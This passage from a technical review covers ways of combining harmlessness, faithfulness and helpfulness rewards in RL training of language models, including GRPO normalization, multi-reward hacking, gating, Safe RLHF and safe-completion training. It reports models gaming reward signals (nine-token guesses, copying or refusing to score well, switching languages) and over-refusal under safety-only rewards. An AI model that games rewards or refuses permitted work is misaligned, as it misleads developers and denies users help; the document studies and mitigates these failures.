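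On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the highest accuracy target gave the best result. Averaged over three runs, it raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and left it 0.101 below its peak instead of 0.149. However, the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached this target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% to 74% of the total, in effect following a schedule. Lower targets, within the covariance's usual range, made no clear difference.

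The schedule itself may still matter. In the instruction-following task, COVER scored 0.714 on following constraints, compared with 0.676 for training with COVER's average weights held fixed, though the two results are within about two standard deviations of each other.

COVER worked best when a score declined slowly. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 0.090 with COVER, instead of 0.141. COVER could not prevent the collapse in summary coverage, because much of the decline had happened by the tenth step, when coverage still had only 35% of the total weight. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only one of four targets reliably reduced the drop and kept accuracy above that of fixed weights. A developer using COVER to protect faithfulness would need to find a suitable target for each model, and would probably need to start with a high weight on faithfulness if refusals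 spread quickly.

### Spread and the GRPO advantage

The variance terms in the covariance law favour scores that vary more. GRPO has this bias too, because it computes its advantage from the combined reward. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculated the correlation between each reward and the advantage for an unweighted sum of rewards and very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this correlation equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For example, two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a total with a standard deviation of about 5.1. Their correlations with the advantage are therefore 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

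They found the same problem when training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured how well the translation matched a reference, which makes it a faithfulness score. The other measured readability and varied more. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually sometimes wrote simple English instead. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7% before training.

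Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them:

A = (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s) + (f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f)

MO-GRPO gives each reward the same spread. With it, Llama's Japanese translations scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 on BLEURT, and the share of non-Chinese outputs in the other experiment fell to 5.6%. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the Japanese translations above the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues instead added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, GRPO's non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% and its results came close to MO-GRPO's. Part of the failure therefore came from a readability score that was easy to game.

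*GDPO* takes a similar approach. According to Lu and Jiang, it too normalizes each reward's advantage separately before adding them.

### A group where separate normalization backfires

Equal spread can be the wrong goal when one score is a pass-or-fail safety check. Suppose GRPO samples four rewrites of an abusive comment. All four stay close to the original, but only two are safe.

| Output | Harmlessness | Similarity | Advantage from plain sum | Advantage with separate normalization |
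|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, closest to source | 0 | 0.90 | −0.96 | +0.39 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0.86 | −1.04 | −0.72 |
| Safe | 1 | 0.84 | +1.04 | +0.72 |
| Safe, furthest from source | 1 | 0.80 | +0.96 | −0.39 |

The plain sum reinforces both safe outputs, while separate normalization reinforces one of the unsafe outputs and penalizes one of the safe ones. In this group, the standard deviation is 0.5 for harmlessness and 0.036 for similarity, so dividing each score by its standard deviation makes a point of similarity worth about 14 times as much as a point of harmlessness. A weighted sum with w = 0.07 would rank the outputs in the same order as separate normalization.

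A similarity difference of 0.10 may reflect a real loss of meaning, or just a change in wording that lowers the encoder's similarity score. Normalization gives it the same weight in both cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO for a related reason, saying that this division amplifies noise in dense rewards.

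Developers can avoid the reversal by giving normalized harmlessness more weight. In this group, any weight above 0.58 would favour both safe outputs. Ichihara and colleagues mention this option because equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, but they did not test it. Developers can instead measure the standard deviations once on a large dataset and keep them fixed. If the standard deviation across the dataset were 0.2 for similarity and 0.5 for harmlessness, the four advantages would be −0.75, −0.95, +0.95 and +0.75. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed values for translation and found that these also prevented the collapse into readability, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. They warn that the right values differ between kinds of text.

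### When the easier reward takes over completely

A more extreme result comes from Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, who prove that in a simple model the easier reward eventually takes over altogether. The model has two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward is for the task itself, such as solving a maths problem, and the auxiliary reward is for something easier, such as keeping the response short. For a single prompt, the policy chooses between three actions with these outcomes:

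| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the primary reward | c | (1 − c)·q | 0 | (1 − c)·(1 − q) |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | c | 0 | 1 − c | 0 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number c measures how compatible the two rewards are, and q is the chance of solving the task when they don't coincide. Pursuing the auxiliary reward always earns at least that reward, but an attempt at the task can fail and earn nothing.

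The theorem applies to *symmetric* rules, which give the same total if the two rewards swap values. The total must also be higher for one success than for none, and at least as high for two as for one. An equal-weight sum qualifies. If c and q are both below 1, GRPO's probability of pursuing the auxiliary reward converges to 1 from any starting policy, even one that strongly prefers the primary action.

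The proof compares the two actions' average advantages. Each action earns both rewards with probability c. The rest of the time, the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action does so only with probability q. An output's advantage never decreases when its own reward increases, so the auxiliary action always has the higher average advantage. The primary action's share may still rise at first, as it did in one calculation with c = 0.1 and q = 0.9, where the primary action started at 45% and the auxiliary action at 5%. The auxiliary action eventually took over.

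These results depend on simplifications. The theorem replaces each random update with its average and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also describes only the eventual outcome, not how many updates it takes to get there. The calculation above took about 10,000 updates to reach a 99% auxiliary policy, and another with less favourable values took a million.

The model also leaves out the output a developer would most want, one that reliably earns both rewards, as the good rewrite would. For a plain sum, the auxiliary action has the higher expected reward by (1 − c)·(1 − q), so GRPO is finding the true optimum of the combined reward. The problem in the theorem is therefore a badly chosen reward. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of a good rewrite, the problem is that the policy rarely samples the best output. Real training can have both problems.

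### Correctness against brevity

Li, Woo and colleagues then trained language models on maths problems. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. The auxiliary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens in one setting and for giving a negative final answer in the other. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

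| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
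| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With an equal-weight sum and the brevity reward, both models stopped working through the problems and wrote nine-token responses containing a guess. Short correct solutions existed, but the models did not learn to find them. With the negative-answer reward, they gave a negative answer almost every time.

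Weighting correctness at 0.9 prevented the collapse in only one case, on the 4B model with the negative-answer reward. Giving brevity a small weight limits its influence less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If none of four responses is correct and only one is short, the short response gets an advantage of +1.73 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. Harder problems produce more groups like this. The 4B model learned to solve more problems than the 1.7B model, which may be why the small weight prevented the collapse there.

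In Li, Woo and colleagues' simple model, removing the division makes the weights matter again, so the primary action wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below q. They trained language models without the division only at equal weights, and those runs collapsed in both settings on both Qwen models.

The minimum of the two rewards gives a response credit only if it earns both, so the theorem does not cover it. With the brevity reward, long correct solutions earned nothing, and the models again learned to guess. The Lagrangian rule, which required at least half the responses to earn the auxiliary reward, also collapsed in all four cases. The rule should have dropped the auxiliary reward soon after the models met that requirement, but accuracy did not recover. By then the responses were probably too similar for training on correctness to find a better approach.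 A constraint that protected correctness might have worked differently.

A KL penalty did not help either. With a coefficient of 0.01 the models still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1 they barely learned anything.

The collapse can also come late in training. With an equal-weight sum that included the negative-answer reward, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B was about as accurate for most of the run as it was with correctness-only training. Its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone.

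### Paying the second reward only after the first

The last row of the table is the method that Li, Woo and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating. It selects one reward as the *anchor* and pays for the other only when a response has earned the anchor. With P for the anchor reward and A for the other, the combined reward is

P·(1 + λ·A) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the value used in the paper, a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. The paper proves that if the primary reward is the anchor, GRPO converges to the primary action for any positive λ, provided that q is above 0 and c is below 1.

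With the brevity reward, the gated 4B model's responses became 44% shorter, and its pass@4 was 0.581, slightly below the 0.634 from rewarding correctness alone. The gate also worked in programming tasks and on larger models. It worked less well on two Llama models with a tighter length limit, where accuracy was 0.657 and 0.627, compared with 0.766 from rewarding correctness alone.

All these experiments used correctness as the anchor, alongside artificial rewards such as brevity or program speed. None used a harmlessness score or a measure of similarity to a source, so applying the gate to those scores is an inference. The difficulty is that a model can earn harmlessness by refusing and similarity by copying, whereas it cannot reliably earn the correctness reward without solving the problem.

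Suppose harmlessness is the anchor and an output must score at least 0.8 on it to pass. With λ = 1, copying gets a reward of 0 and the good rewrite gets 0.90, but refusing still gets 0.55. If faithfulness is the anchor instead, with a threshold of 0.7, refusing gets 0 and the good rewrite gets 0.95, but copying still gets 0.525. Each gate blocks only one shortcut, so training on a group without a good rewrite would still reinforce the other.

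The method for choosing the anchor doesn't solve this problem. Li, Woo and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that moves the model least from where it started, measured by KL divergence per token. In their experiments, training on the auxiliary reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness, because the original model hardly ever produced the shortcuts, whereas copying and refusing are already common. In the simple model, the divergence of a fully trained policy is −log of the starting probability of the action it settles on. For the reference model with 60% copying and 25% refusing, that is 0.51 for copying and 1.39 for refusing. The method would make faithfulness the anchor only because the model already copies more often.

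### Whether harmlessness or faithfulness is easier

A rewriting system can easily raise its harmlessness score by refusing, or its faithfulness score by copying the input. In the simple model, each of these actions earns its own reward every time, so q = 1 and the main theorem no longer applies. Li, Woo and colleagues analyse this case separately and find that if the two rewards never coincide, both GRPO and MO-GRPO converge to whichever action was more likely at the start. This suggests that a chat model that often refuses to rewrite abusive comments would drift towards refusing, while a model fine-tuned on very light edits would drift towards copying. Llama-3.1-8B, which often refused in Yu and colleagues' test, would start with a strong tendency to refuse.

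Real scores also differ in size and spread. A toxicity classifier often gives scores near 0 or 1, while an encoder may score every plausible rewrite between 0.8 and 0.9. If the two scores were simply added, GRPO would mostly optimize for harmlessness. Normalizing each score separately would remove that bias, but it could cause the reversal in the group of four.

For chat models, harmlessness usually looks easier to raise. One short refusal works for nearly every prompt, whereas a high helpfulness score requires a different answer each time. This resembles the contrast between brevity and correctness. The gap is narrower when the helpfulness score rewards safe alternatives, as OpenAI's does. Harmlessness loses its advantage when its score is already near its maximum. Before Lu and Jiang trained a model on a safety dataset, their toxicity classifier gave it an average of 0.999. There was almost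 no variation to reinforce, so the harmlessness score had little influence on training.

In summarization, faithfulness can be the easier score to raise. Lu and Jiang measured it as the share of a summary's words that matched the reference summary in order, and the score rose from 0.155 to 0.794 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. A four-token summary is unlikely to be toxic, so a harmlessness score would not have penalized such short summaries. Both scores could be high for summaries that left out almost everything in the article.

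## Products, minimums and other ways to combine the scores

A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other, so copying and refusing, which are both useless, can score higher than a real attempt at a rewrite. Some other rules limit this compensation. Under others, the prompt or the output determines which score counts.

### Multiplying the scores or taking the lower one

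The product rule sets R = s·f, and the minimum rule sets R = min(s, f). The table compares them with an equal-weight sum.

| Output | Harmlessness | Faithfulness | Weighted sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refusing | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clumsy rewrite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Good rewrite | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

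Both rules rank the clumsy rewrite above copying and refusing. In a GRPO group of only those three outputs, the product gives the clumsy rewrite an advantage of +1.37, refusing −0.39 and copying −0.98. The product therefore discourages refusing, which the weighted sum reinforced in the same group.

The product rule helps only when the group contains a rewrite. If the policy copies 60% of the time and refuses 25%, about 39% of groups of four contain both copies and refusals but no rewrite. In those groups, refusing earns 0.10 and copying earns 0.05, so it still reinforces refusal.

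The product has another drawback. The reward for raising one score is proportional to the other score, so when harmlessness is near zero there is almost no reward for becoming more faithful. For a rewrite with s = 0.05, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.20 to the equal-weight sum but only 0.02 to the product. GRPO partly offsets this, because if every output in the group has s = 0.05, dividing by the standard deviation restores the differences. This fails when s is exactly zero, since all the rewards are then equal. The product still rewards raising the low score itself, since a near-copy with f = 1 gains one point of reward for each point of harmlessness.

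The minimum ignores the higher score, so making the good rewrite more harmless would not raise its combined score. When each score is either 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product. The collapse into short guesses that Li, Woo and colleagues saw with the minimum would therefore have happened with the product too.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, multiplies factors of the form 1 − λ·r, where r is the share of reasoning steps with some fault. Because λ is below 1, no single fault can reduce the reward to zero. Adapted to the two scores with λ = 0.8, the rule would be (0.2 + 0.8·s)·(0.2 + 0.8·f). Copying would earn 0.24, refusing 0.28, the clumsy rewrite 0.36 and the good one 0.77. However, a completely unsafe output could still earn 0.2.

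Both rules also need scores on which zero means "worthless". With the encoder that compresses faithfulness into 0.9 + 0.1·f, refusing beats the good rewrite under both rules, with a product of 0.91 against 0.88 and a minimum of 0.91 against 0.90. Raw Bradley-Terry scores are even less suitable, because two negative scores have a positive product.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Taking the logarithm of the product keeps a low harmlessness score s from shrinking the reward for improving the faithfulness score f, because log(s·f) = log s + log f. Doubling f adds 0.69 to the reward whether s is 0.05 or 0.9. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived a rule of this kind for Bradley-Terry scores in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

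They count an output as good on some quality if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the output's score and r_ref is the reference output's score. This uses only a difference between scores, so their arbitrary zero no longer matters. The transformed reward is

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The logarithm follows from the KL penalty. Suppose we want a policy that behaves like the starting model with its bad outputs filtered out. By Bayes' rule, that policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·P(good). Training with a KL penalty makes the probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(u/β), so at β = 1 the two policies match if u = log P(good). A smaller β makes the filter stricter.

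With two qualities, the filter should keep only outputs that are good on both. If the two judgments are independent for any given prompt and output, the probability of passing both is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

u = log σ(r_s − r_s,ref) + log σ(r_f − r_f,ref)

Adding the transformed rewards therefore acts like a logical AND. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities to one that beats it with probability 0.45 on one quality and 0.99 on the other. The two responses' raw Bradley-Terry scores have the same sum, so training on that sum would favour neither. Training on the transformed rewards at β = 1 multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second by 0.81/0.45, about 1.8.

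Independence is a strong assumption. If a response has a 50% chance of passing each test, the formula gives it a 25% chance of passing both. The true figure would be 50% if the judges who call it harmful were the same ones who call it unhelpful.

The transform also reduces the gain from raising a score that is already high. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is 0.95 when the output beats the reference 5% of the time and 0.01 when it does so 99% of the time. Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Training on raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If it can't, most of that factor of 10 would come from noise.

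The choice of reference output replaces the weight in setting the trade-off. A lower reference for one score makes that score level off sooner, and training then concentrates on the other.

To test the rule, they trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a separate 220-million-parameter reward model for each quality. The reference score on each prompt was the starting model's median for harmlessness and its 75th percentile for helpfulness. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A response counted as a win only if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities.

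The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. The weighted sum's results got worse once the policy moved far, which is typical of reward hacking. The weighted sum also tended to produce responses with one high score and one low one, while the transformed sum's scores were more balanced. The transformed sum also did better without training, when Wang and colleagues drew up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. Because such responses stay close to what the model already writes, Wang and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the AND effect.

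In single-score tests, the transform reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists to look helpful and telling users to consult a professional to look harmless. Both parts of the transform were necessary, since subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing and taking the log-sigmoid alone made results worse than using no transform.

These were small models by current standards, and the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Cosine similarity is not a Bradley-Terry score, so a developer who wanted to apply the transform to rewriting would first have to convert the similarity into a probability that the rewrite is faithful enough.

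### Closing the largest gap

Tchebycheff scalarization sets a target for each score and works on whichever score is further below it, after weighting. For two scores, training minimizes

T = max( w·(s* − s), (1 − w)·(f* − f) )

where s* and f* are the best attainable values of each score. (Qiu and colleagues add a tiny constant to each target.) With both targets at 1 and w = 0.5, this ranks outputs exactly as the minimum does. Other weights tilt it towards one score, which the plain minimum cannot do.

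If the policy has not yet learned the good rewrite, the clumsy one has the smallest T for every w between 0.34 and 0.64, but no choice of weights gives it the best weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues prove more generally that Tchebycheff scalarization can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even when policies must be deterministic.

They define T on average scores, so randomizing can still improve it. A coin flip between copying and refusing has a T of 0.2375, slightly better than the clumsy rewrite's 0.25. A developer who wants consistent behaviour would have to compute T for each output separately. With averages, however, changing the weight w shifts the mixture gradually. The best policy copies 49% of the time at w = 0.5 and 39% at w = 0.6, whereas under a weighted sum it would jump from always copying to always refusing.

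Like the minimum, Tchebycheff scalarization can ignore an improvement in one score that doesn't lower the other. Suppose two rewrites both have s = 0.5, but one has f = 0.6 and the other f = 0.9. At w = 0.5, the harmlessness gap is the larger of the two gaps for both rewrites, so both have T = 0.25, although the second is better. The maximum also has a kink where the larger gap changes from one score to the other, which makes direct optimization difficult. Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by training the policy on a weighted sum whose weights shift towards the score with the larger gap.

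The smooth form replaces the maximum with

μ·log( e^(w·(s* − s)/μ) + e^((1 − w)·(f* − f)/μ) )

When μ is small, this is close to the plain maximum, and when μ is large, it ranks outputs like a weighted sum. With μ = 0.1, the two rewrites get 0.297 and 0.263, so the more faithful one ranks first.

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with the smooth form on resource-allocation problems modelled on running a city. They describe it as more robust than a weighted sum when the Pareto front is non-convex, but their policies still struggled when the front was also broken into separate pieces. The policies had difficulty, too, with an objective that gave no reward until production passed five units, and often put resources into it without reaching that level. A pass-or-fail harmlessness score likewise gives no reward below a threshold, so a rewriting policy might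 give up some faithfulness without making the text safe enough to pass.

### Thresholds and strict priority

A threshold rule rewards harmlessness only up to a required level τ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that amounts to

R = f − λ·max(0, τ − s)

with a large λ. At τ = 0.8 and λ = 10, the good rewrite earns 0.80, refusing 0.10, the clumsy rewrite −2.50 and copying −6.50. Among the outputs that pass, only faithfulness matters, so the good rewrite beats refusing easily. Before the policy has found a good rewrite, however, refusing is the only output that passes. In the group of three, refusing gets an advantage of +1.13 and the clumsy rewrite only +0.17.

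Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, compares outputs on harmlessness first and uses faithfulness only to break ties. Continuous scores almost never tie, so faithfulness would hardly ever matter, and refusing would beat the good rewrite because its harmlessness score is 1.00 rather than 0.90. The rule becomes usable if every output at or above some threshold counts as equally harmless, but the result then depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 changes the winner from the good rewrite to refusing. The *Guide* suggests prioritizing safety by training for it first and for helpfulness afterwards, but the second stage can undo the first unless its reward still includes safety.

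A weighted sum can work like a strict priority for safety when the safety score is pass-or-fail. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this approach for a model that can ask clarifying questions about risky images and requests. Its reward adds a safety term to smaller terms for helpfulness and for asking few questions, and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. Safety is guaranteed to come first only if its weight exceeds the sum of the other weights. When its weight was not that large, the term for asking few questions discouraged the model from asking about risky requests.

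A fixed penalty has a similar effect. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative reward and scores safe ones by their helpfulness. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds a level for refusals. Its hybrid reward starts from a helpfulness score h and caps it:

- unsafe response: min(−10, h)
- refusal: min(−5, h)
- any other response: h

These caps do not quite impose a strict order, because a refusal with h = −12 keeps that score and ranks below an unsafe response at −10.

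The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward for safety alone. The table gives results in percent, with the model's thinking mode off.

| Training reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Safety only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
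| Hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

Rewarding safety alone taught the model to refuse almost everything. The hybrid reward prevented that and slightly improved general response quality on Arena-Hard. The WildGuard classifier rated nearly all of the hybrid model's responses safe, but the larger Qwen3-235B model judged 13.5% of them unsafe. The refusal cap pushes the model to write something even when a request is harmful, and some of those responses may be unsafe.

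### Choosing the score by prompt type

Instead of combining the scores, a developer can decide which one applies. Meta did this for its 2023 chat models. In *Llama 2* (2023), the reward for a response was

- the safety score, if the prompt carried a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness score otherwise

Meta then converted the result to log-odds and standardized it, to keep it in balance with the KL penalty.

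On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If it performed the same way on untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe responses to them would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone. The switch can also lower the reward when a response's safety score rises past the threshold. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but only 0.05 if its safety score is 0.16.

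The tag changes which output scores highest for the library comment. Without it, the good rewrite earns 0.80, the clumsy one 0.50, refusing 0.10 and copying 0.05. With the tag, only harmlessness counts, so refusing scores highest.

More recent systems still switch by prompt type, but many add a penalty for needless refusal. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for any safe response to a harmful prompt. For a harmless prompt, the response must also not be a refusal. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 for a safe answer to a harmful prompt. For a sensitive prompt, it gives 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for answering the question. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses a judge to reward refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones, then multiplies that score by one for correct format and coherence, so a garbled response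 gets nothing.

Lee and colleagues tested the split reward described earlier, with the helpfulness term, on Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 28.7% before training and at most 3.3% afterwards.

With any of these rules, the model still has to recognize which kind of prompt it has received. Larger models seem to do this better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that, in early versions of Beam's training, increasing the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters reduced refusals of acceptable requests by a relative 48.7%. The teacher's pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%, so some trade-off remained.

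### Safe-completion training

Some prompts belong to neither category. A question about the circuit for setting off pyrotechnics might come from someone planning a licensed display or from someone building a bomb. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, one such question, and it answered in full. When they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording, it refused outright. Its training had rewarded it for choosing correctly between complying and refusing, and that choice depended on the prompt's apparent intent.

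For GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded the safety of the response itself. The model first learned from examples of direct answers, partial answers without operational detail, and refusals that offer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then used the product R = h·s as the reward, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the content policy. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to prohibit responses that would meaningfully help someone do harm and to allow some general information that the old policy had required the model to refuse.

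Suppose a full answer to a risky question has h = 1 and s = 0, a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. If no part of the request is safe to answer, a constructive refusal still earns more than a bare one, whereas simply rewarding refusal would give both the same reward.

The stated aim is to maximize helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but a product does not enforce strict compliance. A full answer with a mild violation, at h = 1 and s = 0.7, would score 0.7, higher than the safe general answer. How often this happens depends on how harshly the grader scores borderline violations.

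To compare the method with refusal training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though those models differ in many other ways. A reasoning model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

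In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. For malicious prompts about illicit activity, safety got slightly worse, though the additional failures were probably mild. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point. Much of that increase was to be expected, because the training rewarded refusals with useful alternatives, which score up to 3 on the helpfulness scale, while a bare refusal scores 1.

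People who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged the models' responses to another 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The helpfulness columns show how often they found each model's response strictly more helpful.

| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
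| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The failures also became less serious. In the controlled experiment, reviewers rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled comparison is good evidence that safe-completion training worked better than refusal training for this model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of multiplying the scores, because the two versions differed in their training examples as well as their rewards, and neither used a weighted sum of the same two scores. Much of the gain may have come from scoring the response instead of the apparent intent, or from giving credit for a constructive refusal.

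### Rewards and policies since safe-completions

Several papers from 2026 change what gets scored but not the formula for combining scores. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model that takes a written safety policy and a response as input and returns a graded score. A graded score can reward a partial improvement in safety, which a pass-or-fail score would not. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, the reward model gave better combinations of safety and helpfulness and avoided excessive refusals.

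*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives separate rewards to different segments of a model's reasoning. The model learns to consider both risky and harmless readings of a prompt before it settles on a safe answer. The trained model refused harmless requests less often than models with standard safety training, which tended to cut off risky lines of thought early. The paper found that separate rewards were necessary because a single reward at the end could not properly credit each part of the reasoning.

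Two other approaches avoid combining the scores into a single reward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes, so that it still refuses the same requests but explains why and offers alternatives. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) combines policies instead of scores, on the grounds that a weighted reward is sensitive to each score's scale and that the gradients from conflicting preferences interfere with each other.

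## Treating harmlessness as a constraint

A threshold can apply to a policy's average score instead of to each output. The developer sets a limit on expected harm, and training looks for the most faithful policy that stays within it:

maximize E[f] subject to E[c] ≤ d

Here f is the faithfulness score (the helpfulness score in chat training), c is a *cost* that is higher for more harmful outputs, and d is the limit. The cost can be a harmlessness score with its sign reversed, in which case the limit sets a minimum for average harmlessness.

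Suppose the system that rewrites abusive comments must average at least 0.80 for harmlessness. Always producing the good rewrite would average 0.90, so the best policy gives up some harmlessness to gain faithfulness. It produces the good rewrite 88% of the time and copies the insult the other 12%, averaging 0.80 for harmlessness and 0.82 for faithfulness.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to chat models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

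The first step was to collect separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then compared pairs of responses twice, once for each quality. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when a single choice had to cover both.

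The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The harmlessness data trained a cost model C, whose loss has two extra terms. For a pair in which response a is more harmful than response b, the loss is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(h_a·C(a)) − log σ(h_b·C(b))

where h is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, as if each response had also been compared with an imaginary borderline response of cost 0. The cost therefore has a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack.

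Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Training alternates between two updates:

1. PPO updates the policy, using (reward advantage − λ·cost advantage)/(1 + λ) as the advantage.
2. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ changes according to log λ_new = log λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit).

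The average cost is a moving average over recent responses, and α sets how fast λ reacts. With α = 0.04 and λ = 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to 1.08, and an average cost 2 points below the limit lowers it to 0.92. The weight on harm therefore rises while the policy violates the limit and falls once it complies.

Dai and colleagues ran this procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, with a limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness also improved. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had successfully attacked the model.

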